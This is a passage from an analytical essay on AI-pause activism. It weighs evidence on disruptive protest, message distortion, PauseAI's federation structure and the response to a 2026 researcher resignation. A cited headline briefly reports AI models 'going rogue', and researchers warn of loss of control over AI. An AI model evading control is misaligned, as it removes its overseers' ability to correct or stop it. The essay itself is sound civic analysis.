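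The target may also be out of reach. If the count stalls at 20,000, there is no march, and opponents can cite the shortfall. A series of lower thresholds would produce some events along the way, such as a rally in any city where 500 people have pledged. The Tea Party's experience favours this approach, because its rallies took place in hundreds of counties at once and left local groups in place afterwards.

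### Attention and sympathy in the 1960s

Disruption appeals to small groups because it doesn't need a crowd. During one week in November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, often with only one or two people on each. By the end of that week, 92% of British adults in one survey said they had heard of the group. But a group can become well known without becoming popular, and some of the best evidence on this comes from the American civil rights era.

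*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, a period of large nonviolent protests, then fell almost as quickly. When protesters used violence, the New York Times ran longer articles, closer to the front page, than it did for nonviolent protests. But the press wrote about violent protests in terms of riots, looting and police, and the public began to worry about law and order.

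Wasow used rainfall, as Madestam and colleagues had, to test whether violence changed votes. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. Rain made them less likely, so Wasow compared wetter and drier counties and estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. When he simulated that year's presidential election without the violence, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the time.

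Wasow also found that the Democratic vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. This figure is much less reliable because he could not use rainfall to estimate it. Dickens objects that people may have protested more in places that were already becoming more Democratic. The study is therefore good evidence that violence backfired in 1968 and weaker evidence that peaceful protest worked.

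Other riots have had different effects. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for certain local education measures. In an article by Daniela Blei, Enos warns against applying Wasow's findings directly to the present, because racial tension was close to its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

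The peaceful protests of the 1960s involved a lot of lawbreaking, so people often cite them to support civil disobedience. But Wasow found that they were most effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Television viewers could see the injustice. A sit-in at a segregated lunch counter also broke the rule it opposed. When police politely remove someone from the doorway of an AI company, viewers see only a person who was in the way, and need a separate argument to understand why the person was there.

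### Does a radical group help the moderates?

Some activists accept that disruption makes them unpopular but argue that it helps the cause by making groups like PauseAI look reasonable in comparison. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect would be negative if the public lumped the groups together and turned against them all.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a more moderate group. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches, while others read about one that blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. All of them then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Those who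 had read about the radical tactics liked the moderate group slightly more. The second experiment, on climate groups, had a similar result, with average support for the moderate group rising from 69 to 73.

The gain came from the radical group's tactics, and its aims made little difference. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades might make a pause seem moderate, but its demand for a permanent ban will not. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants compared two groups within minutes. Someone who reads about a blockade in March and meets a PauseAI volunteer in June might remember only that AI protesters are a nuisance.

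Social Change Lab tested the effects of disruption outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil's week of protests on the M25. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes the results, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a version in 2024.

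A UN climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed the news more closely would have heard about both the conference and Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil went with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, and that it probably would have gone with both if the conference explained everything. The tactic's main weakness is that the moderate group gained supporters without gaining support for its policies. People who already disliked such groups even seemed to turn slightly further against climate policies, though this trend was weak.

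Experiments on how disruption affects support for the cause itself are mostly discouraging. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020) reports six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the movement's central aim. This happened largely regardless of their politics.

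*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey experiment with 8,001 French adults that compared a peaceful march with occupying an office, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers found no sign that a moderate group benefited from the more extreme actions.

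Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies with a milder result. Disruption made people dislike the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it harmed the wider movement or its cause. However, their samples of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults were much smaller than the French one, so they could easily have missed modest harm.

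On balance, disruption reliably reduces support for the disruptive group, sometimes reduces support for the cause, and may or may not help moderates. The climate movement can withstand some of this loss because most people already know that climate change is an issue and can tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil. Few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI. Social Change Lab thinks a positive flank effect may work best in large movements, where the distinction between moderate and radical groups is clearer.

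### Blockades and hunger strikes against AI companies

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices inconvenience fewer bystanders than a blocked motorway does. Laura Thomas-Walters, an Extinction Rebellion activist who co-wrote a review of climate protest research, told Grist that disruption should target institutions such as banks, corporations and universities. A little evidence supports this. When Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies, which it suspects was because the public suffered less. But occupying an office also reduced support in the French experiment.

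A blockade inconveniences AI company employees, some of whom are potential allies. More than a thousand of these employees signed the 2026 statement asking for tools to slow AI development. An engineer considering speaking out may be less inclined to if the activists outside treat everyone in the building as an enemy. Stop AI could reply that employees have had years to speak out and that most still go to work.

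The argument for civil disobedience also rests on urgency. If a company may be about to cause everyone's death, trespassing in its doorway seems a trivial offence, and obeying the law could look like a failure to take the danger seriously. But urgency justifies breaking a minor law only if doing so reduces the danger. A blockade that delays employees for an hour does not slow training, so its value depends almost entirely on how the public and politicians react.

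A group that tries blockades should therefore decide beforehand what would make it stop. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* recommends checking regularly whether a tactic still has public support or has begun to provoke hostility. Polling is expensive for a small group, but the group could show a few hundred people a news report about its latest action, show others a report about a peaceful rally, and compare the two audiences' views on AI regulation. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in 2025, saying it had won its demand for no new North Sea oil and gas licences.

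Hunger strikes don't fit any of these experiments well. Feinberg and colleagues define extreme actions as those that people see as highly disruptive or harmful to others, but hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. Wouters and Walgrave found no clear effect of protesters' commitment, but they signalled it with a plan for another march, which shows much less commitment than Michaël Trazzi's week without food outside Google DeepMind. Since nobody has good evidence that a hunger strike changes policy, and a long one can cause permanent injury or death, no group should ask its volunteers to go on one.

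### Violence and the rules against it

In 2026 someone attacked the home of an AI company's chief executive. Such an attack is wrong whatever it does to public opinion, and Dickens says he would recommend against violence regardless of what the research found. It is also useless as a way to stop AI, because the company and its competitors can carry on without one executive. Campaigners want governments to negotiate a treaty, and officials are less likely to meet people they associate with threats to life.

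A violent attack may not make peaceful groups look moderate, because opponents have every reason to blame the whole movement. Simpson and colleagues warn that this could cancel the benefit to moderates or even reverse it. The radical group in their first experiment sometimes advocated violence, but participants read about two clearly separate organisations, and nobody tried to connect them. In 1968, the voters who recoiled from violence moved towards a candidate who promised law and order.

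Peaceful groups can try to publicly distance themselves from radicals. According to *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gain support when they actively do this. A group that does so is more believable if it already has a rule that it has enforced.

AI groups agree on nonviolence but differ on which other tactics they allow. Stop AI accepts trespass and arrest. PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence also rules out attacks on a person's character. A rule that broad could discourage fair criticism of a powerful executive, and members may take it less seriously if it groups insults with assaults. A narrower rule against violence, threats, and harassing people at home would be easier to remember and enforce.

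The rule also has to work in online chat groups, where most newcomers first appear and few people know each other. Moderators need to know who decides whether to remove someone. They should report a credible threat to the police rather than argue with the person who made it. Local leaders can help earlier by making sure that a new member who has just concluded that everyone they love may die has something lawful to do that week, and company from people who would notice if they started talking about hurting someone.

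## Keeping the message intact as it spreads

Most people will hear about a pause from someone other than the campaigners who wrote the demand. A volunteer explains it to a friend, a speaker adapts it for a crowd, and a reporter cuts it to a sentence. What people hear can change at each step, in four main ways:

1. People leave out or alter details when they retell the message.
2. New members bring other concerns, and the movement drifts towards them.
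3. Coalition partners add their own demands, which dilute the original one.
4. A company, party or other interest co-opts the movement, turning its support to another end.

Only co-optation is deliberate. Retelling, drift and dilution can distort a message even if everyone involved means well.

### What survives a retelling

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. They formed 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical with suspected side effects. That person then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

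In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 reached the second retelling and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven pieces of their own, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also grew less alike, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

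People passed on the alarm more reliably than the facts. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than worrying ones, and listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated chains of like-minded people, even a balanced message tended to become one-sided, in line with what those people already believed.

Fear of AI may therefore spread more reliably than any particular policy. A volunteer might say that governments should agree on a verified pause because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and someone four conversations later might hear only that AI is dangerous. But the experiment's participants had never studied triclosan and had no reason to remember six articles about it. Less of the message should be lost when a volunteer repeats one demand and hands over a flyer.

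If each retelling keeps a given point with probability 0.8, the chance that the point survives four retellings is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The table shows how this chance changes with the accuracy of each retelling and the number of retellings.

| Chance that one retelling keeps the point | After 2 retellings | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

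The assumption that each of four retellings keeps 80% of the message may be too optimistic, since the typical chain kept only 13 of 30 pieces at the first step. If the other three steps each keep 80% of what reaches them, only 22% of the original message survives.

If each retelling is 80% accurate, cutting the number of retellings from four to two helps about as much as raising the accuracy to 90%. A campaign can cut retellings by sending people to its own website or inviting them to meet a trained volunteer. Repetition also helps, because even at 80% accuracy, someone who hears the message through two separate chains of four retellings has a 65% chance of getting the point from at least one.

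Each extra point makes the whole message less likely to be passed on intact. If a demand has two parts that survive independently, the chance that both survive four retellings is 17%. A conditional pause is especially likely to be distorted, because people may remember "pause" and forget "if every other company does the same".

### The fidelity model

Effective altruists have had a similar problem. The press reduced some of their arguments about careers to advice to earn as much as possible and give it away. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports that movement, adopted a "fidelity model", under which campaigners judge a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether its audience is likely to reconsider, and whether the speaker can learn from misunderstandings. A long conversation does well on all four, while a political argument on Twitter does badly.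 The centre therefore turned away from the mass media towards conferences, books and podcasts.

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner who has advised politicians on social media, accepts the model but rejects the idea that a movement should stay off social media. If a movement doesn't describe itself there, other people will, and newcomers will meet an "almost you", a distorted version of the movement that may put them off before they hear the real one.

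This objection is stronger for AI campaigners than for effective altruists, whose intellectual community can grow slowly through people who understand it well. Campaigners need a constituency large enough for legislators to notice, and building one requires the mass media. They should probably use it to make one point and leave the details for conversations.

PauseAI's name helps protect its message from distortion because, as PauseAI UK points out, a reporter who names the group also names its main demand. The name doesn't cover a treaty or inspections, though, so people still have to learn about those another way.

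### When newcomers care about something else

A movement's message starts to drift when it recruits people with other priorities. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, the PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms, and called the risk of the group becoming merely anti-AI "a real one". This is one person's guess about a small chapter, but a modest difference in that share could determine what a chapter stands for.

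A chapter might start with 20 founders who all care most about extinction. If half of the newcomers share that priority, the founders' view always keeps a majority. If only 40% share it, people with other priorities will make up half the chapter once 100 newcomers have joined, and a majority as more join. They could then elect new leaders and choose different campaigns without breaking any rule.

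Members can also change their minds after joining. PauseAI UK presents job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on a single spectrum that society moves along as AI becomes more powerful, and it hopes that concern about the nearer dangers will lead people to worry about extinction. A chapter could test this by asking members their main concern when they join and again six months later.

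The Australian chapter protects its message by steering conversations back to extinction, but people who joined because of data centres may eventually notice that the chapter never campaigns on that issue.

### The London march of February 2026

The march of 28 February 2026 is the clearest example of dilution in this movement. PauseAI UK ran it with Pull the Plug and other groups that had different priorities. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) also named Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

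On its event page for the march, PauseAI asked the chief executive of every AI company to state publicly that they would support a pause if everyone else paused at the same time and independent auditors checked. But the pitch on a sign-up form for the same event, *March Against The Machines*, was about AI reshaping how people in Britain work, write, think and talk to each other. Some marchers may therefore have arrived without knowing that the march was demanding a pause.

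About 300 people set off from OpenAI's office near King's Cross, stopped outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google to hear speeches, then went to a church for an assembly. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that one guest, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. Another attendee, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, estimated in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that about half of the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. The attendee liked the speech by Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, but felt that generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies overshadowed the references to extinction.

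sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, had the opposite complaint. This marcher thought the speakers and organisers spent too much time on the dangers of superhuman AI and made the technology sound more impressive than it is. A march that tried to represent both groups left at least one person from each side feeling that the other had taken over.

The organisers may not have had similar numbers of supporters at the protest. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug were equally represented, which would mean at most 150 people each. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* estimated from event sign-ups that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI supporters three to one, which would mean about 75 people from PauseAI.

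### What reporters and marchers passed on

Some accounts of the march included the demand, while others left it out. According to da Rui and Fournes, the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the event, and newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal illustrated stories about public concern with photographs of placards demanding a pause. A photograph can show the word "pause" to a large audience without showing the conditions attached to the demand.

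Real Media's *Pull the Plug* described the march as a call for regulation. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a hostile Spectator column about apparently the same event, also recalled a speaker calling for regulation. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), by one of its media volunteers, kept the request for a pause but put the crowd in the thousands, whereas Evans counted 100 people at the opening rally.

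PauseAI's leaders also seem to have changed the story. Da Rui and Fournes claimed that, at the assembly after the march, people worried about present harms had come to support a pause, but a commenter who had attended replied that nobody converged on anything. According to the commenter, groups of about eight discussed their concerns, one person from each table reported back, and someone combined the reports into a longer list. Extinction was on that list because some people had arrived already worried about it. The commenter added that the organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march, which PauseAI's event page confirms.

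*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* gives a similar account of the assembly. At its author's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that everyone could agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Neither attendee heard every conversation, so a few people may have come to support a pause, but the claim that the assembly converged on that position is probably wrong. The people who made the claim were the best placed to protect the message, but they had turned a list of worries into an endorsement of their own policy.

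The commenter also said that a PauseAI representative's speech didn't mention existential risk, and had noticed the same omission in the group's campaigns to reach British MPs. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk. Several of them gave speeches, so both accounts could be right. Transformer quoted Fournes, the head of PauseAI, listing safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, then saying that everyone has reached the same conclusion: "slow down". That is a weaker demand than the pause in the organisation's name.

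Some participants thought the dilution was worth accepting. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, commenting on the blog post, judged that it did little harm and that the partners had brought in more people. PauseAI UK's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen. The volunteer also thought that fear of losing power to AI could sensibly lead people to worry about extinction.

By the end of 2026 the groups were drawing separate crowds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later, hundreds joined a march that Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, presented the march as opposition to AI's dominance over ordinary people's lives.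 It was again called March Against the Machines, but Pull the Plug's invitation asked for democratic oversight and regulation rather than a pause, a change that someone who had marched in February could easily have missed.

A protest with one organiser can keep its message clearer than one run with partners. After PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street in September, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) put extinction in its headline and quoted the group's director, Joseph Miller, on both the danger and the pause. However, warnings about extinction were already widely reported that month, so the absence of partners may not be the only reason the message came through.

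Partners in a joint march can prevent some of the confusion by agreeing beforehand on one sentence to put on every sign-up page and have every speaker repeat. They could also allocate speeches in advance, since a few speakers probably affect the message more than hundreds of marchers do. But some partners will refuse to repeat a demand they don't share, and the march will be smaller.

### PauseAI's rules and what they cost

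PauseAI changed its leadership in December 2025 and reorganised as a federation. Under its charter, each chapter adopts the same values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter can add to these documents but not contradict them, and decides most other things for itself.

A shared charter makes drift easier to see, because members can compare a campaign with a written text. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, since changing an outdated demand means changing it for every chapter at once. The difference between adding to the charter and contradicting it can also be unclear. A strict reading might have stopped the German professors' statement, one of the federation's most successful projects, because it asked only for red lines.

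Every member signs the code of conduct, so the group can say who belongs to it and remove people who break the rules. Someone has to investigate complaints and decide them fairly, which takes time in a group run mostly by volunteers. The code also can't stop someone who never joined from turning up with a PauseAI placard.

The central team licenses PauseAI's name to the chapters and can revoke the licence. It will probably hesitate to do so, because that would punish every volunteer in a country for what a few leaders did. A chapter that lost the name might also keep its members and mailing list. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes said PauseAI was still working to bring web domains and social media channels under central control. Until this is done, a chapter that lost its licence could keep using accounts with the PauseAI name.

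PauseAI's local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and important requests go to the communications director. This means fewer untrained people speak for the movement. But a radio producer who needs a guest that afternoon may not wait for an answer, and the best guest may be a local teacher rather than a national spokesperson. Chapters could approve a few local speakers in advance and let them answer routine requests without asking.

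Most retelling happens in conversations, which none of these rules cover. A movement therefore has to train people in its core story before giving them responsibility. They need to be able to explain what the danger is, why a company can't solve it alone, and what governments should do. PauseAI supplies approved training material and holds conferences for organisers. Two conferences a year with 80 people each would train 160 people, while about 2,400 apply to volunteer. Most applicants will never lead a group, but conferences can't train everyone who will talk about PauseAI.

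Chapters therefore have to train their own volunteers, and each generation of trainers retells the message. If a point has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling, about a third of the fourth generation will have lost it. Trainers can avoid this by always teaching from the same written text or recorded talk, not from what their own trainer told them. They should also have trainees explain the story in their own words, because a volunteer who has only memorised it will struggle when a legislator asks a question.

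Training delays growth. If a shocking event brings in thousands of people next month, a group that requires two evenings of training will turn many away or leave them waiting. A movement has the best chance of training people well while it is small, but that is also when it has the fewest trainers.

### Two organisations with one name

PauseAI can't use its licence to control PauseAI US, which is outside the federation but has almost the same name. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal argued that anything either group does, good or bad, reflects on the other, and that only a new name, not a disclaimer, will change this.

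The argument is convincing because people often drop disclaimers when they retell a story. Da Rui and Fournes opened their appeal by explaining that it was not about PauseAI US, but much of the discussion underneath was about PauseAI US.

That discussion centred on public posts by Holly Elmore, PauseAI US's director. One commenter accused her of repeated, unfair personal attacks on the commenter and others, including an Anthropic employee, and refused to donate to either organisation while they shared a name and Elmore led the American one. PauseAI US's development director replied that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise, so it is valuable to confront them with the view that the work is morally wrong. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, found much of the argument appealing and thought it was probably good overall to have someone like her around. Critics answered that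 they objected to personal attacks, not to moral criticism of working at an AI company.

These readers disagreed about whether Elmore's posts help, but a donor's opinion of the posts affected their opinion of PauseAI, a separate organisation with no authority over her. Legal separation can limit PauseAI's liability for what PauseAI US does, but it can't stop one organisation's reputation from affecting the other's.

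Renaming either group would make the separation clearer. But if PauseAI UK changed its name, it would lose the recognition and search ranking it considers crucial, which let people who become worried about AI find it without advertising. It would also lose a name that states its demand. If neither group changes its name, both could at least add their country or the word "Global" to it on every placard and press release. That would help reporters, though a passer-by would probably still remember only "PauseAI".

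### Could someone else take over the movement?

Another commenter relayed an objection from a private group chat that a social movement creates a large "blob" of political will, which a better-organised interest can turn to its own purposes. The result might be rules that entrench the largest AI companies, or restrictions that leave China as the only country pursuing advanced AI. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US agency founded in 1887 to regulate railways, which critics say the railways came to control. The commenter considered co-optation a serious danger but still supported campaigning for a halt.

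Other readers pointed out that the same thing can happen to any attempt at regulation, including one that experts negotiate in private. Anyone who uses the objection to argue against a movement also has to show that a captured movement would be worse than unregulated competition. The commenter answered that private negotiations have some natural protection. They do seem better protected from outsiders, because fewer can join, but industry lobbyists also find it easier to influence a small, unobserved meeting.

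PauseAI replied that it isn't building a blob, by which it means people who take an occasional action or share a grievance without a clear demand, as in Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against economic inequality. PauseAI relies on a precise demand that makes tampering obvious, members who expect industry to try to mislead them, and a nonpartisan position that makes it harder for one party to absorb the movement. It also tries to balance central and local power so that nobody can capture the whole movement by winning over a few leaders.

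A PauseAI Australia director gave an example of members being watchful. A volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When the director raised the idea with other chapters, a representative who had campaigned on climate warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham scheme to make themselves look responsible. An organisation without people from older movements might have missed that risk.

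The demand itself is easier to weaken than PauseAI suggests. In February, marchers asked chief executives to support a pause "in principle", and PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as already won over. According to the attendee's blog post, his exact words were "I think so". A chief executive can say this without changing any plans, because the pause depends on everyone else stopping too, which may never happen. If the other chief executives had said the same, PauseAI could have announced a victory while all their companies continued training.

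A better protection would be to publish, before anyone offers a deal, which systems must stop, who will inspect the data centres and what would allow training to resume. Members and journalists could then compare any "pause" announced by a company or government with those terms. The commenter who relayed the objection also suggested that outsiders should be able to see easily who has the authority to state the movement's demands. PauseAI Germany's single contact for politicians does this on a small scale.

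### Central control and local initiative

A powerful centre protects the movement from a rogue chapter but makes the centre a more valuable target. Someone who gained control of PauseAI's board, or a donor it depended on, could change the official message and threaten to revoke the licence of any chapter that objected. Da Rui and Fournes point to the integrity of the current leaders, but those leaders will eventually be replaced. Requiring a large majority of chapters to approve any change to the central demand would protect the message, though it would also slow decisions.

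Much of PauseAI's best work also started in its chapters. The German group organised the professors' statement on its own, and the French group ran a campaign around a G7 summit, then packaged it for others to copy. A central office approving every project would have been slower and might have understood local politics less well. Da Rui and Fournes compare their federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without waiting for the brain.

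The comparison fits what the movement aims to do better than what it has done so far. By the movement's own account, its most visible successes of early 2026 were mostly planned before the new structure existed, so they show that local initiative works but not that the charter keeps chapters together. The charter will face a harder test when a fast-growing chapter wants to campaign on a different issue.

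PauseAI could reasonably limit central control to its name, main demand, rule against violence and statements to the national press. Chapters could decide the rest, including which concern to raise first and which partners to march with, as long as the main demand appears on the sign-up page. This would leave some inconsistency between countries, but that matters less than losing the volunteers chapters depend on because of tighter control.

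The federation could also measure distortion. Someone from another chapter could phone 20 volunteers in each country and ask what PauseAI wants and why, then ask 20 people leaving that country's next march the same questions. If volunteers can explain the treaty but marchers can't, the speeches and placards should explain it better. If the volunteers give different answers, the chapter should train them before it recruits more.

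## Turning a surge of attention into lasting support

A chapter can spend years recruiting people a few at a time and then hear from thousands in a week. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, built much of their 2016 book *This Is an Uprising* around such moments, which they call trigger events. An accident, an arrest or a scandal makes a familiar problem suddenly feel urgent, and people with no connection to any campaign want to act. More people join than any organisation could have recruited by itself, but interest soon fades. On this view, only groups that already exist when the event comes can keep many of the newcomers. PauseAI relies on the same idea, since da Rui and Fournes include readiness for a sudden event among their five conditions for a pause.

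Two American nuclear accidents show why the theory is appealing, although earlier activism was not the only difference between them. In October 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted down, and hardly anyone protested. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also partly melted down. By then activists had been fighting nuclear power for years, and within six weeks at least 65,000 people marched in Washington. But in 1979 Pennsylvania's governor also advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and a thriller about a reactor accident had just opened. The theory is also hard to disprove, because people tend to call something a trigger event only after a movement has grown from it.

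### What has to be ready

A group that hopes to keep newcomers needs at least five things before they arrive:

- a sign-up form that asks where people live and how they want to help
- welcome calls within days
- local groups that people can reach
- a next action with a date or a specific request
- spokespeople who can explain the danger and the demand that same day

Pull The Plug asked people signing up for its December march to give their postcode and say whether they wanted to march with a bloc, such as students or trade unionists, and how they could help, from fundraising to making placards. The postcode is probably the most useful answer, because organisers can use it to put each person in touch with their local group and MP.

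Welcome calls are likely to be the bottleneck. PauseAI holds a group call once a fortnight and asks its onboarding volunteers for two to five hours a week. If 20,000 people signed up and 2,000 of them wanted a half-hour conversation, the calls would take 1,000 hours. Twenty volunteers would need ten weeks at five hours a week each, or 25 weeks at two hours. Many of those waiting would lose interest. A daily group call for 100 people would reach all 2,000 in 20 days, though each person would get less attention.

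Local leaders take longer to prepare. PauseAI was training them before the surge, and the invitation to *PauseCon London '26* was aimed at people willing to build groups back home.

ControlAI had a next action ready for Americans. It supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a web page with a script for phoning a representative. The page was online by 9 September, and callers could use it to ask for support for a bill already before Congress. The bill would make AI companies keep the means to shut down their models, report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before release, but it would not pause AI development. Nathaniel Moran, one of its two sponsors, says in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". A group that has no action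 of its own ready may find its new supporters campaigning for someone else's milder demand.

Petitions also depend on timing. A UK Parliament petition calling for international action on superintelligence had 63 signatures in June 2026. It needed 10,000 for a government response and was due to close on 20 September, less than two weeks after the surge began.

Spokespeople need to get their figures right, because a surge of attention multiplies mistakes. In Foot's article on PauseAI UK's September protest, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade became a 10% chance "by the end of the decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Spokespeople can't control what a newspaper prints, but they can make such errors less likely by giving the source and the exact period every time.

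### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

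Senior colleagues backed Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Leaders of some AI companies also called for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) took this as proof that the two had never disagreed about the facts.

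Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that Coxon had a better argument than Leike or Sharma. He attributes the difference mainly to a change in public opinion. Opposition to data centres became a majority view for the first time in February and March 2026, so many people were already angry with the industry by September.

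Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a small chance event, such as which accounts share a post first, can start it.

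Both explanations should worry an organiser. Someone who was already angry about electricity bills may sign up after reading about extinction but still care mostly about the bills. Someone who signed up because everyone was talking about Coxon may drop out when people start talking about something else.

### From sign-ups to marchers

Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign by 18 September, but he doesn't give a source for the number or say what signing up involved. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told him that "huge numbers" were joining for the first time. Earlier in the year, the group had only about 20 regular helpers behind the scenes, so even 20,000 sign-ups would have meant 1,000 per helper.

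PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street within about a week of the resignation, on 15 September according to Foot and on 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Larger events followed:

| Date | Event | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 17 September | Stop the AI Race, outside a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| Tuesday 20 October | Irreplaceable's walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office |
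| Saturday 21 November | PauseAI's march from the BBC to Downing Street | Between "hundreds" and about 1,000 |
| Saturday 5 December | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion's march on the same route | Hundreds |

Press accounts differ on the size of the November march. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the crowd in the hundreds. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS, reports about a thousand people, most of them young. Mills gives the same figure without saying who counted, and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far.

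The difference matters because PauseAI UK was already growing before Coxon became widely known. It had estimated that its protests doubled in size about every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people at the February march would grow to about 710 by 21 November, so a crowd of 1,000 would exceed the trend by 290 and a crowd of 500 would fall short. But the February crowd included Pull the Plug's supporters. If only 150 people came to support a pause, as one commenter estimated, the trend gives about 360, and a crowd of 1,000 would be nearly three times that.

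The share of sign-ups who marched depends on how many signed up, how many came and how many would have come anyway. "Tens of thousands" could mean from 20,000 to about 90,000.

| Assumption about the November march | Share of 20,000 sign-ups | Share of 50,000 | Share of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 came, all through the surge | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 came, 300 of whom would have come anyway | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
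| 1,000 came, 710 of whom would have come anyway | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 500 came, 300 of whom would have come anyway | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

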